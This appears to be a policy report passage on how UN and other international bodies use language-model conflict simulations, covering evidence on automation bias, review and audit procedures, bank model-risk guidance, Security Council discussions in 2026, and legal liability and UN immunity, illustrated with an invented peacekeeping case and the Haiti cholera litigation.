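Security officials tend to be overconfident even without AI simulations. In Friedman (2025), *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think*, 1,894 officials from more than forty NATO allies and partners judged the chances that various statements were true. Statements they rated 90 percent likely were true only about 58 percent of the time. Their average Brier score was 0.280 (lower is better), worse than the 0.250 they would have scored by answering "50 percent" to everything. These were quick survey answers, but quick impressions often shape considered assessments.

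*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) reports the most relevant experiment on automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it or despite contrary evidence. The experiment compared 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point with 702 members of the public from nine countries who were of similar age and had also attended university. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile from the shape of its wings and tail. They then received a recommendation from what they were told was an algorithm or a human analyst, and could change their answer.

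In the easier rounds where an algorithm gave advice, cadets switched to a wrong answer on its advice 3.9 percent of the time, and members of the public did so 9.0 percent of the time. These figures understate the problem because they include rounds in which the advice was right. When Kahn and colleagues looked only at rounds with wrong advice and adjusted for differences between the participants, the rates were 8.3 percent for cadets and 18.2 percent for the public.

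The researchers suggest that West Point's training in AI and decision-making may explain the difference, but acknowledge that they can't prove it. The cadets also knew more about AI than the public and took the test three years later. Horowitz told Defense One (2026) that the cadets' training was "probably not representative of the average military right now". Judging wing shapes in ten seconds is also very different from judging a rebel group's intentions over several weeks.

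Cadets changed their answers in 8.5 percent of rounds when told that the adviser had undergone extensive testing, and in 4.6 percent when told that testing was still under way. Kahn and colleagues had assigned these descriptions at random, so the "tested" adviser was no more likely to be right, although they interpret the difference as well-judged trust. An unverified claim about testing nearly doubled the adviser's influence, which suggests that a slogan like "95 percent accurate" in a vendor's sales presentation could also sway buyers.

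### Ignoring sound advice

People also reject good advice, sometimes with terrible results. In 1988 the American warship USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the plane as a civilian airliner, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected that identification.

The paper's own experiment is weak evidence on the error of rejecting correct advice. Cadets were recorded as rejecting correct advice from the algorithm in 44.4 percent of rounds and the public in 45.1 percent, but these figures count anyone who kept their first answer. They are so high that they probably include many people who already agreed with the advice.

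A better test took place at COP21, the 2015 UN climate conference in Paris. In *COP21 climate negotiators' responses to climate model forecasts*, Bosetti, Weber and colleagues asked 217 policymakers there, over half of them active negotiators, how much the world would warm by 2100. The researchers then showed them the main climate models' forecasts for a particular level of emissions and asked again. Most people moved towards the forecasts, but on average they stayed closer to their earlier views than to the forecasts. Only 19 percent adopted the forecasts almost exactly, and 18 percent did not move at all.

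Business students who saw the same forecasts moved further. Active negotiators ended up further from the forecasts than the other policymakers, perhaps because they were reluctant to depart from their country's official position. Some participants may also have had good reasons to doubt the models. Still, a mediator who has publicly favoured one option may be similarly slow to accept a result that favours the other.

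Organisations do not always seem to want a neutral-looking number, especially when it threatens someone's job. Samotin, Friedman and Horowitz (2022) interviewed national security professionals about why US intelligence had not systematically adopted crowd forecasts, which are often more accurate than traditional analysis. The main reasons were bureaucratic politics, decision-makers' lack of interest in probabilities, and ignorance of how well the method worked.

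None of these experiments used a language model that could argue for its advice, so they don't show how people would respond to one. Kahn and colleagues note that AI errors now often look plausible. They also cite a review by Romeo and Conti, which found that oversimplified or demanding explanations can increase misplaced trust, especially among people who know little about AI. This suggests a language model's explanations could make automation bias worse. But they might also help a sceptical official accept good advice, so an office needs to know which effect is stronger among its own staff.

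### When a human decides

Organisations often answer these worries by promising that a human will make the final decision. How much that helps can be worked out for a simple case. Suppose a model picks the better of two options with probability q. A reviewer accepts correct recommendations with probability a and wrong ones with probability w, and chooses the other option whenever she rejects one. The final choice is right with probability

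qa + (1 − q)(1 − w)

Suppose a model's recommendations are right 70 percent of the time. A reviewer who accepts 90 percent of the correct recommendations and half of the wrong ones raises accuracy to 78 percent. A reviewer who accepts 90 percent of both lowers it to 66 percent, because her rejections are unrelated to the model's mistakes.

A human decision is therefore a safeguard only if the person can tell good advice from bad. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) examines Tesla's Autopilot, Boeing and Airbus aircraft, and US air defences, and warns that automation bias can lead even knowledgeable users into obvious errors. Perry World House's *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* argues that the main danger of military AI is people's over-reliance on it, rather than the technology itself. A better tool may even make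 its users less careful. A review by Lyell and Coiera, cited by Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, found that people made more automation-bias errors when the automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied.

The best evidence for human decisions comes from child protection in the United States. Grimon and Mills (2025) ran a randomised trial with a sample of 4,681, reported in *Better Together?*, in which some workers had access to an algorithm while they decided which reports of possible maltreatment to investigate. Hospital admissions for child injuries fell by 21 percent. The workers did not follow the algorithm mechanically, and Grimon and Mills estimate that workers using the algorithm would do better than the algorithm alone.

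That is an impressive result, but child protection workers see many similar cases, and hospital records later show what happened to the children. A mediator may face a choice once in her career and never learn what would have happened if she had chosen differently. She can be a real safeguard only if she has information that didn't come from the model, enough time to examine its assumptions, and a manager who will accept a refusal. According to UNSSC, UN practitioners on a 2026 conference panel wanted human analysis throughout the work with data, which is much better than having someone sign off at the end.

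### Briefing practices and the evidence for them

The mediator should write down her own judgement before she sees the output. Otherwise nobody, including her, can later tell whether the simulation changed her mind. There is little evidence that this improves decisions. Everyone in the aircraft experiment answered before receiving advice, so it offers no comparison with people who saw the advice first. The practice also has a drawback, since the negotiators in Paris stayed close to their first estimates. Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser found that people who had to express their estimates as numbers became more overconfident. She could write down a range and her reasons, and keep the note private until the decision, so that she can change her mind freely.

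Showing a range has better support, provided the briefing also shows how the results are spread within it. Bosetti and colleagues gave some participants only the average and range of the climate forecasts, and others a dot for every model as well. Policymakers who saw the dots generally ended up with beliefs closer to the forecasts. The business students showed no such effect, so an office should test its charts on the people who will use them. Vivalt and Coville likewise found that people responded more to new evidence when they saw the middle half of the distribution along with the confidence interval. A chart for the subsidy decision could show the results at 35, 62 and 80 percent, and those of any rival model, as separate labelled points.

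A briefing should also state what would change the result, such as a survey finding that few people would join their neighbours' protests. The evidence for this advice is indirect. In a 2025 study, Friedman asked some officials how likely it was that Boko Haram had killed more civilians than ISIS since 2010, and asked others the reverse. Across 280 questions paired this way, the average answers to the two versions added up to 110 percent instead of 100. People seem to find it easier to imagine why a statement is true than why it is false.

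Asking only "Will there be unrest?" may therefore push the answer upwards. Friedman recommends judging several possibilities together and looking for evidence against the favoured one. In 2002, US analysts concluded that Iraq was importing aluminium tubes to enrich uranium, but the tubes were for conventional rockets. Friedman suggests weighing both explanations from the start could have helped. For the subsidy, the office could ask for the chances of calm, peaceful strikes and violent unrest, which must add up to 100 percent.

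Brief training is easy to provide, and direct evidence supports it. Some of Friedman's officials spent about two minutes reading about how overconfident earlier participants had been. Their average Brier score was 0.274, compared with 0.291 for the others. This was a real improvement, but answering "50 percent" every time would still have produced a better score, and the study didn't test whether the effect lasted.

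Someone should also have the job of arguing against the result. The closest evidence is about ordinary discussion rather than an assigned critic. *Biased Policy Professionals* reports experiments in which staff of the World Bank and Britain's former aid department interpreted evidence to fit their ideology, and finds that discussion may reduce some biases. But Friedman warns that discussion among like-minded people can make their views more extreme. The critic should therefore come from outside the team, and should also know the country and be able to rerun the model. In the subsidy example, the critic would make the best case for the 35 percent result.

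Finally, the office should log who saw the output, what they thought beforehand, what they decided and why. The log should include occasions when someone rejected the result, because otherwise it can't show when people wrongly dismissed a sound one. Logging doesn't immediately affect a decision, and its main purpose is to help people learn from their mistakes. A university's emergency team already keeps such a record routinely.

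### The graduation ceremony

*What Makes LLM Agent Simulations Useful for Policy Practice?* (Li, Das and Shirado, 2025) describes 16 months of work with five emergency-preparedness and communications staff at a university. It is one of the few detailed accounts of a language-model simulation changing what an organisation does.

The first version simulated 100 students spreading rumours online during a lockdown. The staff thought the subject was important but saw little use for the simulation, because much of the real communication would happen in private channels, where nobody could compare it with the simulated version. The researchers switched to simulating a stadium evacuation during the annual graduation ceremony, which the team could watch.

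The errors in the early evacuation models were useful because they prompted staff to point out what was missing. One member of staff noticed that every agent moved at the same speed and asked about people with disabilities. Another pointed out that students would look for their families. At the real ceremony in May 2025, more than half of the attendees were family or friends, and the worst congestion formed where students went to meet them. The researchers then rebuilt the simulation with about 13,000 agents, and the staff judged that it matched an ordinary exit, which takes about 20 minutes.

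They used this version to compare options. Moving the volunteers who direct the crowd made little difference, while opening an unused exit in the northwest corner cut the time to evacuate 80 percent of people by 23 percent. The staff adopted new guidance for volunteers and separate procedures for different emergencies. The extra exit had the clearest simulated benefit and went to a feasibility review. The team recorded all this in its after-action report, which it writes after every major event.

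The staff checked the model against a routine event and then trusted it more in situations nobody had observed, a process Li and colleagues call a "trust bootstrap". This is sensible up to a point, but it can also create false confidence, because people leaving a ceremony calmly provide little evidence about how they would behave during a bomb threat. Li and colleagues acknowledge that they never observed a real emergency or tested whether the new procedures made anyone safer, and they warn that growing trust can lead people to overlook errors. They also found that when the simulated setting lacked detail, the agents' realistic behaviour became a liability because it made the model look more relevant than it was.

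They conclude that such simulations are most likely to be worth the effort when a similar event recurs and people can observe it, when users control what they might change, and when they can discuss the results in practical terms. They say national security strategy often lacks the first two conditions. Peace talks usually lack them too, since no two rounds are alike and the parties control most of what matters. Even at the university, staff could not fully carry out some changes to how bomb threats are handled, because the police would take command.

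The study gives reasonable support for using simulations in some conflict-zone work. For example, a mission could watch an ordinary food distribution in a camp, check a simulation of the queues against what it saw, and then use the simulation to test another gate or a different order of arrival. The study gives very little support for using a simulation to predict whether a rebel commander will accept a prisoner exchange.

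Showing people a faulty simulation and asking what is missing could also help with the commander. A former negotiator might see the simulated commander agree to something on the spot and remember that the real one never decides anything without consulting his brother. The university team could check a correction like that at the next graduation, but the mediator may have no chance to check hers before the talks begin.

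## Arranging independent review and oversight by member states

An office that has commissioned a simulation is badly placed to judge it, because its staff chose the supplier, defended the cost, and may need results urgently for upcoming talks. Several existing bodies could check the model instead, although they were not set up to review conflict simulations.

### Who can check a model

In 2014 a committee of senior UN managers endorsed the Three Lines Model. The staff who run a project are the first line, risk and compliance specialists are the second, and internal auditors are the third. External auditors and member states check the organisation from outside. For a conflict simulation, the main reviewers could divide the work as follows.

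| Reviewer | What it can usefully check | What it should be able to inspect | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commissioning office | Whether the tool suits the question and passed its tests | Everything, including the parties' confidential positions | Wants the project to succeed |
| Internal audit | Whether staff followed the rules on approval, buying, testing and records | Contract, approvals, test plan, logs of use | Seldom employs modellers |
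| Evaluation office | Whether the tool improved decisions | Decision logs, interviews with users | Usually arrives after the decision |
| Board of Auditors | Whether the organisation got what it paid for | Payments, deliverables, internal controls | Has little reason to examine a small contract |
| Joint Inspection Unit | Whether organisations across the UN have sound rules for such tools | Policies, lists of models, a sample of cases | Can only recommend |
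| Governing body | Whether the organisation should do this work at all | The other reviewers' findings and a list of what the office withheld | Members may be parties to the conflict |

At the UN Secretariat, the Office of Internal Oversight Services does both internal audit and evaluation, while UNDP has a separate office for each. The Board of Auditors audits both organisations. Its members are the heads of three national audit offices, elected by the General Assembly.

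An auditor can be useful without knowing anything about modelling. In the CulturePulse case, an auditor could probably tell from the invoices and deliverables whether UNDP received software, a design or only advice, but couldn't tell from them whether the model was any good.

The Joint Inspection Unit has the widest remit, since its 11 inspectors cover 28 UN organisations. The six reports it issued in 2025 dealt with the management of the UN Environment Programme, sexual exploitation and abuse, donors' oversight demands, overhead rates, ombudsmen and health services, and none was about AI (Joint Inspection Unit, 2026). Its 2026 programme includes a review of digital transformation, whose outline mentions AI, and a review of how organisations apply the Three Lines Model. The unit also expects to finish an earlier review of data governance. In any of these three reviews, inspectors could ask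 organisations whether they keep a list of the models they use to make decisions, but the programme doesn't mention conflict models.

The unit could hardly inspect every simulation itself, because it has 13 reviews on its 2026 workplan and its research assistants usually work on two or three at once. When the World Meteorological Organization asked the unit to review its governance, it also gave the unit a grant of $65,000, more than half the value of UNDP's contract with CulturePulse.

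The unit also can't force anyone to act. Organisations accepted about 79 percent of the recommendations it made from 2017 to 2024 and say they have carried out 81 percent of those, or 64 percent of the total. UNDP accepted fewer than two in three, the second-lowest rate of the 28 organisations, though it reports carrying out nearly all of those it accepted. The organisations supply these figures themselves, and the inspectors plan to verify a sample in a review under the 2026 programme. The inspectors' authority covers only the efficiency of services and the proper use of funds, so they don't determine whether a particular official did wrong.

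A governing body can ask the unit for a review. After a management crisis at UNOPS, the UN's project-services agency, the boards of UNDP and several other agencies asked the unit to examine their own governance and oversight, according to UN Today, a magazine for international civil servants. UNDP's board could make a similar request about simulations.

The World Bank, the EU, the African Union and NATO are outside the unit's remit. The World Bank has its own internal auditors and an Independent Evaluation Group, and the European Court of Auditors audits the EU institutions. The court's 2024 audit of the EU's AI ambitions covered investment and coordination, not the models officials use in their own decisions.

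### How experts review a finding of famine

The Integrated Food Security Phase Classification (IPC) is an existing example of fast expert review on a politically charged subject. It is a partnership of UN agencies, governments and aid groups that sorts areas into five phases, from minimal hunger to famine. A working group in each country does the analysis, and a separate Famine Review Committee checks any finding of famine.

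According to IPC (2025), a review can start when the country group concludes that at least one area is in famine, when its members fail to agree, when the IPC's global support unit is concerned about an area, or when one of the global partners officially requests it. UN News' *What is famine?* gives a narrower rule, under which the committee convenes when more than 20 percent of the affected people are in the worst phase. The IPC's broader list has an advantage when a government belongs to the country group, because the government can't block a review by refusing to agree, and its refusal can even start one.

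The committee has four to six independent specialists in food security and nutrition, according to Devex's *How is a famine declared*. A preparation team first reviews the country group's analysis. The committee then assesses the amount and reliability of the evidence on food consumption, malnutrition and deaths. FEWS NET (2024), a famine early-warning network funded by the United States, says the whole process takes two to three weeks.

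The committee's labels keep the severity of hunger separate from the quality of the evidence. According to an IPC presentation, "Famine" and "Famine Likely" describe equally severe conditions, but "Famine" requires adequate evidence on three outcomes, while "Famine Likely" rests on limited evidence. "Risk of Famine" means famine has a reasonable chance of occurring, even if it isn't the most likely outcome.

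On 17 November 2020, the country group in South Sudan asked for an outside check because its members couldn't agree how many people in six counties were in the worst phase (IPC, 2020). The checkers found that some indicators in Pibor county had passed the thresholds for that phase, and the famine review began on 19 November. The review committee later classified part of Pibor as Famine Likely.

Gaza was a harder test. By late 2024 IPC assessments were projecting imminent famine in the north, but the committee had not declared one, citing uncertain death figures and mixed indicators. NYC Food Policy Center's *A Brief History of Famine Declaration, and a Perspective on Gaza* recounts that in December the United States pushed for the retraction of a famine warning for north Gaza. FEWS NET, which had issued the warning and depended on American money, withdrew it. The official finding of famine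 came on 22 August 2025, 522 days after the first evidence by the Center's count.

That delay is a serious argument against demanding such strong evidence, because a late finding can delay food. The committee's defenders can reply that its earlier restraint made its eventual finding harder to dismiss. Reviewers of a conflict simulation have an easier choice. They can be strict because, if they withhold approval, the mediator still has her own judgement and other sources for the talks.

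Warring parties have rejected the findings despite the involvement of independent experts. In July 2026 COGAT, the Israeli agency that coordinates civilian affairs in the Palestinian territories, rejected an IPC analysis of Gaza as biased. It complained that the analysts had not contacted Israeli officials before publication and had ignored official data, according to Ynet's *'Severe conditions in Gaza'?*. Sudan's army chief, Abdel Fattah al-Burhan, has called reports of famine "rumours" and psychological warfare, according to allAfrica's *Hiding Sudan's Famine* (2026). A review panel can address the complaint about contact by sending officials its draft for comment and publishing their reply, but no procedure is likely to satisfy a commander who denies that there is a famine.

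The committee sometimes goes beyond grading evidence. In October 2026 it called for diplomatic pressure on Sudan's warring parties and their backers, according to Lebanon24's *السودان أمام أسوأ السيناريوهات.. المجاعة تهدد دارفور وكردفان*. The call may well have been right with so many lives at risk, but it also helps those parties portray the experts as opponents. A panel reviewing a simulation should decide only whether the evidence supports the proposed use.

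Most of the procedure would suit conflict models, including the multiple triggers, small outside panel, short deadline and separate grading of evidence. The thresholds would not work because they depend on measuring hunger through surveys, and a survey can't settle a what-if question. Critics already call the IPC a black box because it has no transparent formula for turning mixed evidence into a phase. A panel judging a what-if result would have even more discretion, so it should publish its reasons as well as its label.

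### How banks check their models

Banks use models to estimate, for example, how many borrowers will default. On 17 April, the Federal Reserve and two other American regulators issued *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), which replaced the 2011 guidance on checking these models. It is meant mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

A bank that follows the guidance keeps an inventory of the models it is developing or using. Before a model's first use, someone validates it by examining the design and comparing its output with real outcomes. If the need is urgent, the bank can use the model before validation, but it should tell people about the limitations and consider controls such as limits on use. Staff who want to use a model for a new purpose should consider whether that use needs further analysis. The bank should still understand and monitor a model it bought,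 even if the supplier keeps some details secret. Internal auditors check whether the whole system is rigorous, rather than repeating the validation.

The regulators also want "effective challenge", meaning criticism from people who know enough to find a model's faults, are independent enough to be objective, and have enough influence to get the faults fixed. A reviewer can easily meet only some of these conditions. A data scientist on the mediator's team may have the knowledge but not the independence or influence, while a senior auditor may have both but know too little about prompts to find the faults.

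Reviewers most need influence when they want to stop people from using a model. Under the 2011 guidance, control staff were supposed to have the authority to restrict a model's use. The new version is less strict, and regulators won't criticise a bank merely for departing from it, though they can still act against unsafe practices. Reviewers of conflict models need the authority described in the 2011 guidance, because if they can only advise, they will probably lose an argument with an envoy who has a meeting the next day.

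The guidance does not cover generative or agentic AI, which the regulators describe as novel and rapidly evolving. Language-model simulations would therefore fall outside it even if a bank ran them. The OCC, another of the three regulators, announced plans in its companion bulletin, *Model Risk Management* (2026), to request information about banks' use of such systems. A rule-based simulation of fleeing households is closer to the models the guidance covers, although its definition of a model refers to statistical, economic or financial theories.

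The regulators' guidance recommends assessing models together as well as individually, because several may share data or an assumption. This would be especially useful at the UN. Suppose four UN offices use the same company's language model to simulate four different wars. If the model makes every armed group too willing to compromise, all four simulations will be wrong in the same way, and a reviewer who sees only one may think that group is ready to compromise. A shared inventory would show that the four simulations have a common source of error.

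Comparing a model's output with actual outcomes works poorly in mediation, because mediators have no equivalent of a bank's record of how thousands of loans turned out. Banks also lose money when their models fail, which gives them a reason to listen to reviewers, whereas most of the people who would suffer from a bad ceasefire model are outside the organisation that runs it.

### Governments that are also parties to the conflict

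A governing body can end a project, but its members may include governments that are fighting in the simulated war, arming one side or paying for the software. If a UN mediator simulated talks between Russia and Ukraine and gave the Security Council a full account, Russia, as a permanent member, would learn how the UN expected it to negotiate.

A government may dispute a model because it knows of an error, such as the wrong commander in charge of the northern front, or simply because it dislikes seeing its offensive fail. These objections can sound similar, so reviewers can ask the government which assumption it rejects and what value it would prefer, then rerun the model with that value. The dispute matters to the decision only if the result changes, in which case the reviewers should report both versions and any evidence for each.

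Donors can also gain influence through the conditions they attach to funding. In its 2025 report on donors' demands, the Joint Inspection Unit found that these demands had intensified as voluntary contributions grew, and that governing bodies had limited knowledge of the conditions that executive heads accept. A donor could therefore negotiate access to a model of its rival without the rest of the board knowing. The organisation should tell the board about every condition on funding for a simulation, and no condition should give a donor more access than other states have.

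The Joint Inspection Unit's inspectors in 2026 include nationals of Russia, the United States and Iraq. Even an independent inspector from a country at war should probably not review a model of that war, if only to prevent anyone from using the inspector's nationality to discredit the findings.

### What the Security Council did in 2026

The Security Council held several meetings on AI in 2026, and some touched on the UN's own tools. In March, *Maintaining International Peace and Security in the Age of Rapid Technological Change* (2026), by the research organisation Security Council Report, described the Council's engagement with new technology as limited, fragmented and politically contested.

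On 2 September the Council held an informal interactive dialogue, which France organised with Latvia. France's ambassador had announced that it would cover AI in conflict resolution, including ceasefire monitoring, peacekeeping and the fight against disinformation, according to ABC Color, a Paraguayan newspaper. The subject was relevant to the Council's own work because peacekeepers could use such tools. A meeting on 23 September dealt instead with the risk that humans will lose control of AI, according to Sada El-Balad's *مجلس الأمن يعقد جلسة رفيعة المستوى حول مخاطر الذكاء الاصطناعي*.

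A new informal expert group on technology, peace and security met for the first time on 18 November, according to Global Issues' *Security Council LIVE* (2026). Greece, Latvia and eight other members of the fifteen-member Security Council had set it up. Sada El-Balad's *مجلس الأمن يبحث اليوم مخاطر الذكاء الاصطناعي والتقنيات الناشئة على أمن الملاحة* reports that Russia has reservations about a broad role for the Council on AI. Little information about the group's discussions is public. It could become a place where members get technical advice about models, though nothing public suggests that it has taken on that task.

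Latvia's president chaired the open debate on 24 November, which drew speakers from 85 states and six international organisations, according to Huế ngày nay's *Việt Nam kêu gọi phát huy vai trò của công nghệ* (2026). UN Secretary-General António Guterres said AI could improve planning in peace operations, provide evidence for mediators and let them consult thousands of people. He also called for credible, independent oversight, as reported in Yeni Şafak's *UN chief warns AI is transforming warfare, urges action on autonomous weapons*.

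Several states also discussed the UN's own use of AI. Viet Nam wanted more technology in early warning, mediation and decision support, according to VietnamPlus' *Vietnam ready to join UN member states in responsible use* (2026). ETV Bharat's *At UNSC Meet, India Flags Risks Of AI Misuse In Conflicts* (2026) reports that India thought AI analysis could help the UN anticipate crises but warned that manipulated data can undermine decisions. Russia's ambassador said that no AI or analytical tool could replace people in dealing with the parties to a conflict, according to TASS's *Pillars of international security remain relevant despite technological changes*.

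The UN's own use of AI was therefore on the agenda, but these accounts mention neither conflict simulations nor any plan to audit the UN's models. Guterres's call for oversight concerned advanced AI systems in general. Yeni Şafak's *Latvia sets AI focus for first-ever UN Security Council presidency* reports that Latvia's ambassador had said beforehand that the Council did not intend to set global AI rules, which she considered a matter for the General Assembly. The Council would not need such rules to ask who had checked a model used for one of its own briefings.

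*Aware but Unwired*, a report published on 9 September by New York University's Center on International Cooperation, identifies five gaps in how the Council deals with AI.

1. The Council has no structured access to technical expertise on the risks of AI.
2. Its work on individual countries does not consistently take AI into account.
3. Existing mechanisms struggle to establish who is responsible for risks that AI creates.
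4. Its members have not worked out what AI means for Article 39 of the UN Charter, under which the Council decides that a threat to peace exists.
5. The Council has fallen behind the rest of the UN in using AI for its own work, including prevention, mediation, peace operations and sanctions monitoring.

The fifth gap is that AI is used too little, rather than checked too little. If the Council closed this gap before the first, members would receive more computer-generated analysis but have no one to tell them how far to trust it.

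The centre doubts that the permanent members could agree on a dedicated new body, and recommends adapting existing tools, for example by holding recurring briefings on AI. Similarly, any UN official whose briefing relies on a simulation could attach the reviewers' finding. This would require a review of the simulation but no new body.

### A sample review procedure

A UN organisation could adopt the following procedure as an internal rule, alongside anything it has taken from the 2024 Framework for a model policy. The numbers are only examples.

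1. Trigger. A review starts when anyone proposes to use a simulation for mediation strategy, the deployment of peacekeepers, aid allocation or a public warning. It also starts when the organisation's own specialists disagree about a result already in use, when the language model or the conflict changes substantially, or when a fifth of the governing body's members request it. The commissioning office cannot block it.
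2. Reviewers. The head of internal audit draws five people by lot from lists of modellers, negotiators and country specialists that the governing body approved in advance. No reviewer may have worked for the supplier or be a national of a party to the conflict or of a state that funds the tool.
3. Access. The panel receives the code, prompts, logs and test results, and can rerun the model. It reads the parties' confidential positions on the organisation's premises, and no government sees them. If the supplier refuses access, the panel reports that it could not review the model.
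4. Time limit. The panel has 15 working days. In an emergency, two of its members can issue a provisional finding within 48 hours, which expires after two weeks. Until there is a finding, nobody may use the simulation for the decision.
5. Published finding. The panel chooses one of four labels: supported for this use, supported within stated limits, not supported, or could not be reviewed. It publishes the label with its reasons, any dissent, the model's version and an expiry date. The governments concerned have five days to comment on the draft, and their replies appear beside the finding. If publication would endanger secret talks, the panel postpones both the comments and publication until a fixed date.

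Either of the last two labels bars the proposed use. Only the head of the organisation can overrule the panel, and must do so in writing, with a copy to the Board of Auditors and, once secrecy is no longer required, to the governing body.

Excluding nationals of the warring parties from the panel removes some of the people who know the conflict best, so they should give evidence to it without voting. Hostile governments could also use the one-fifth rule to delay a tool indefinitely by requesting repeated reviews, so member states should be able to request only one review of each version unless they have new evidence.

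The procedure takes five people 15 days, or 75 days of skilled work in total, which is probably more than it took to set up a simulation with free software. A training course would not trigger a review, and an office that finds the review too much work for a real decision can choose a simpler method.

The panel would probably have to label the simulation "not supported" for the mediator's choice about the prisoner exchange, because the panel would have as few comparable past talks to draw on as her own team. If the talks were four days away, two reviewers could do little more in 48 hours than read some transcripts and check whether the answer stayed the same with a different language model.

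## Answering for harm when a model has shaped a decision

Independent reviewers can stop an office from using a bad simulation, but they can't compensate people harmed by a bad result that gets past them. No public record links a death to an international organisation's conflict simulation, so this section uses an invented case to show how the rules would work.

A UN mission keeps 40 peacekeepers, on loan from a member state, beside a market town. A company's language model simulates the coming month 200 times, and a militia attacks the town in eight of the runs. An analyst writes in a briefing note that the simulation shows the district is safe. On 4 March the head of the mission orders the platoon to another district, and on 19 March the militia kills 31 people in the town.

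She had another reason to move the platoon, because the government that supplied the soldiers had twice asked for a less exposed posting. But a local women's group had reported strangers asking about patrol times, which was a reason to leave it there.

### Who is responsible

Software has no legal duties, so legal responsibility depends on what people did with it. The closest thing to a general set of rules is the 2011 Articles on the Responsibility of International Organizations, written by the International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts. The Articles are not a treaty. The General Assembly only took note of them, and courts can choose whether to follow them. According to the commentary, reproduced in *Progetto di articoli sulla responsabilità internazionale delle organizzazioni internazionali* (2011), several articles rest on limited practice, so these are closer to proposals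 for developing the law than to a record of existing law.

Under Article 4, an organisation commits a wrongful act when conduct attributable to it breaches one of its international obligations. The order to move is easy to attribute. Article 6 treats the official acts of an organisation's staff as acts of the organisation, so the order and the analyst's note both count as acts of the UN.

The soldiers are a harder case because they still belong to their national army. Article 7 attributes the conduct of borrowed troops to the organisation if it has effective control over that conduct. If the platoon left because the head of mission ordered it to, the UN is responsible. If the government at home secretly told the platoon's commander to leave regardless of what the head of mission decided, that government may be responsible instead. Under Article 48, both can be responsible for the same wrong,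 but under Article 62 a state doesn't become responsible just by being a member of the UN.

Whether the company counts as an agent of the UN depends on what it did. Article 2 defines an agent broadly, as someone whom the organisation has charged with helping to carry out one of its functions. A company that only sold a licence is probably a supplier. If its employees ran the model inside the mission and drafted the note, they look much more like agents, and the UN would have to answer for what they did.

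Even if attribution were settled, the families would need to identify an obligation that the UN broke. Peacekeeping mandates usually require a mission to protect civilians within its capabilities, but it is doubtful that this creates a duty to any particular town. A mission with one spare platoon and two threatened districts has to leave one district exposed. Article 33 also leaves open whether individuals, and not only states and organisations, can make any claim under the rules.

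### Proving that the model mattered

The families would have to show that the head of mission saw the result, that she would otherwise have kept the platoon in place, and that the platoon would have prevented the killings. Suppose it is certain that she saw the result. Suppose also that there is a 50 percent chance she would otherwise have kept the platoon there, and a 60 percent chance that 40 soldiers would have deterred the militia. The chance that the simulation made the difference is then

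0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3

A court that asks whether something is more likely than not would reject the claim, although neither link is far-fetched.

Some courts award a share of the loss instead. In July 1995 Dutch peacekeepers at Srebrenica helped remove about 350 men from the UN compound, and Bosnian Serb forces later killed them. In 2019 the Supreme Court of the Netherlands held the Dutch state liable for 10 percent of the relatives' losses because it estimated that the men would have had a 10 percent chance of survival if they had stayed. Under the same approach, the families of the market town might recover 30 percent of their losses if a court agreed to hear their claim.

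They would also struggle to show that the simulation was wrong. It produced an attack in 4 percent of runs, and one real attack doesn't disprove that estimate. They would do better to argue carelessness. The analyst described a result of eight attacks in 200 runs as "safe", perhaps nobody had tested the model for this use, and somebody ignored the women's warning.

All the evidence for that argument is in the UN's files. In Haiti, scientists could trace a strain of cholera without the UN's help, but nobody outside the UN can reconstruct a briefing. Section 4 of the Convention on the Privileges and Immunities of the United Nations (United Nations, 1946) makes the UN's documents inviolable wherever they are, so a national court can't order the mission to hand over the note. If the contract gives the UN ownership of the logs, as a sensible buyer would want, the protection probably also covers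 the copies on the company's servers.

### What happened to the Haiti claims

Section 2 of the same convention gives the UN "immunity from every form of legal process" unless it expressly waives that immunity in a particular case. A waiver doesn't allow a court to seize UN property. Under section 18, officials are immune for what they say and do in their official capacity. The Secretary-General has a duty to waive an official's immunity where it would impede justice and a waiver would not harm the UN, but he decides whether both conditions are met.

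In exchange, section 29 requires the UN to provide "appropriate modes of settlement" for disputes over contracts, other disputes "of a private law character", and disputes involving officials who are immune. A claim over a car accident is a typical private-law dispute. The convention specifies no consequence if the UN fails to provide a way to settle such disputes.

Cholera broke out in Haiti in October 2010, and victims sued the UN in New York. According to *Georges v. United Nations* (2016), a ruling by the US Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit, they alleged that the UN had brought in peacekeepers from Nepal, where cholera was surging, without testing them. They said that waste from the peacekeepers' base had seeped into a tributary of the Artibonite, the main water source for tens of thousands of people.

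The victims argued that the UN could not claim immunity under section 2 while it ignored its duty under section 29. The judges disagreed. Section 2 contains a single exception, an express waiver, which implies that there are no others. Treaties normally use words such as "provided that" to make one promise conditional on another, and no such words connect the two sections. The UN never appeared in court, but the US government read the convention as the judges did, and American courts give the government's reading of treaties great weight.

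The court did not decide whether the UN had caused the epidemic or whether it had kept its promise under section 29. A second lawsuit, *LaVenture et al v United Nations*, also failed. It argued that the UN had already waived its immunity by repeatedly saying it would accept liability for damage its peacekeepers caused outside "operational necessity".

The UN's earlier refusal of the victims' direct claims matters even more for the market town. In 2013 it declined to consider them under section 29 because they would involve a review of political and policy matters. Where to station a platoon is more clearly a policy matter than sewage from a base, so the families should expect the same answer.

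Philip Alston, then the UN's expert on extreme poverty, called the UN's position "morally unconscionable, legally indefensible and politically self-defeating". *Case of the Day* (2016), a post on the lawyer's blog Letters Blogatory, said "legally indefensible" was clearly wrong, given the court's ruling, but agreed that the UN ought to offer the victims some remedy.

In December 2016 Secretary-General Ban Ki-moon apologised to the Haitian people over the cholera epidemic and proposed a $400 million package. The UN accepted moral but not legal responsibility, so the victims had to rely on voluntary donations. According to UNDP's *Financial Reporting on Sources and Uses of Funds* (2026), donors had given the UN's cholera fund $21.9 million by the end of 2025, about 5.5 percent of the target. Nearly half came from the US aid agency. The fund had 56 cents left and had received no donations in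 2025.

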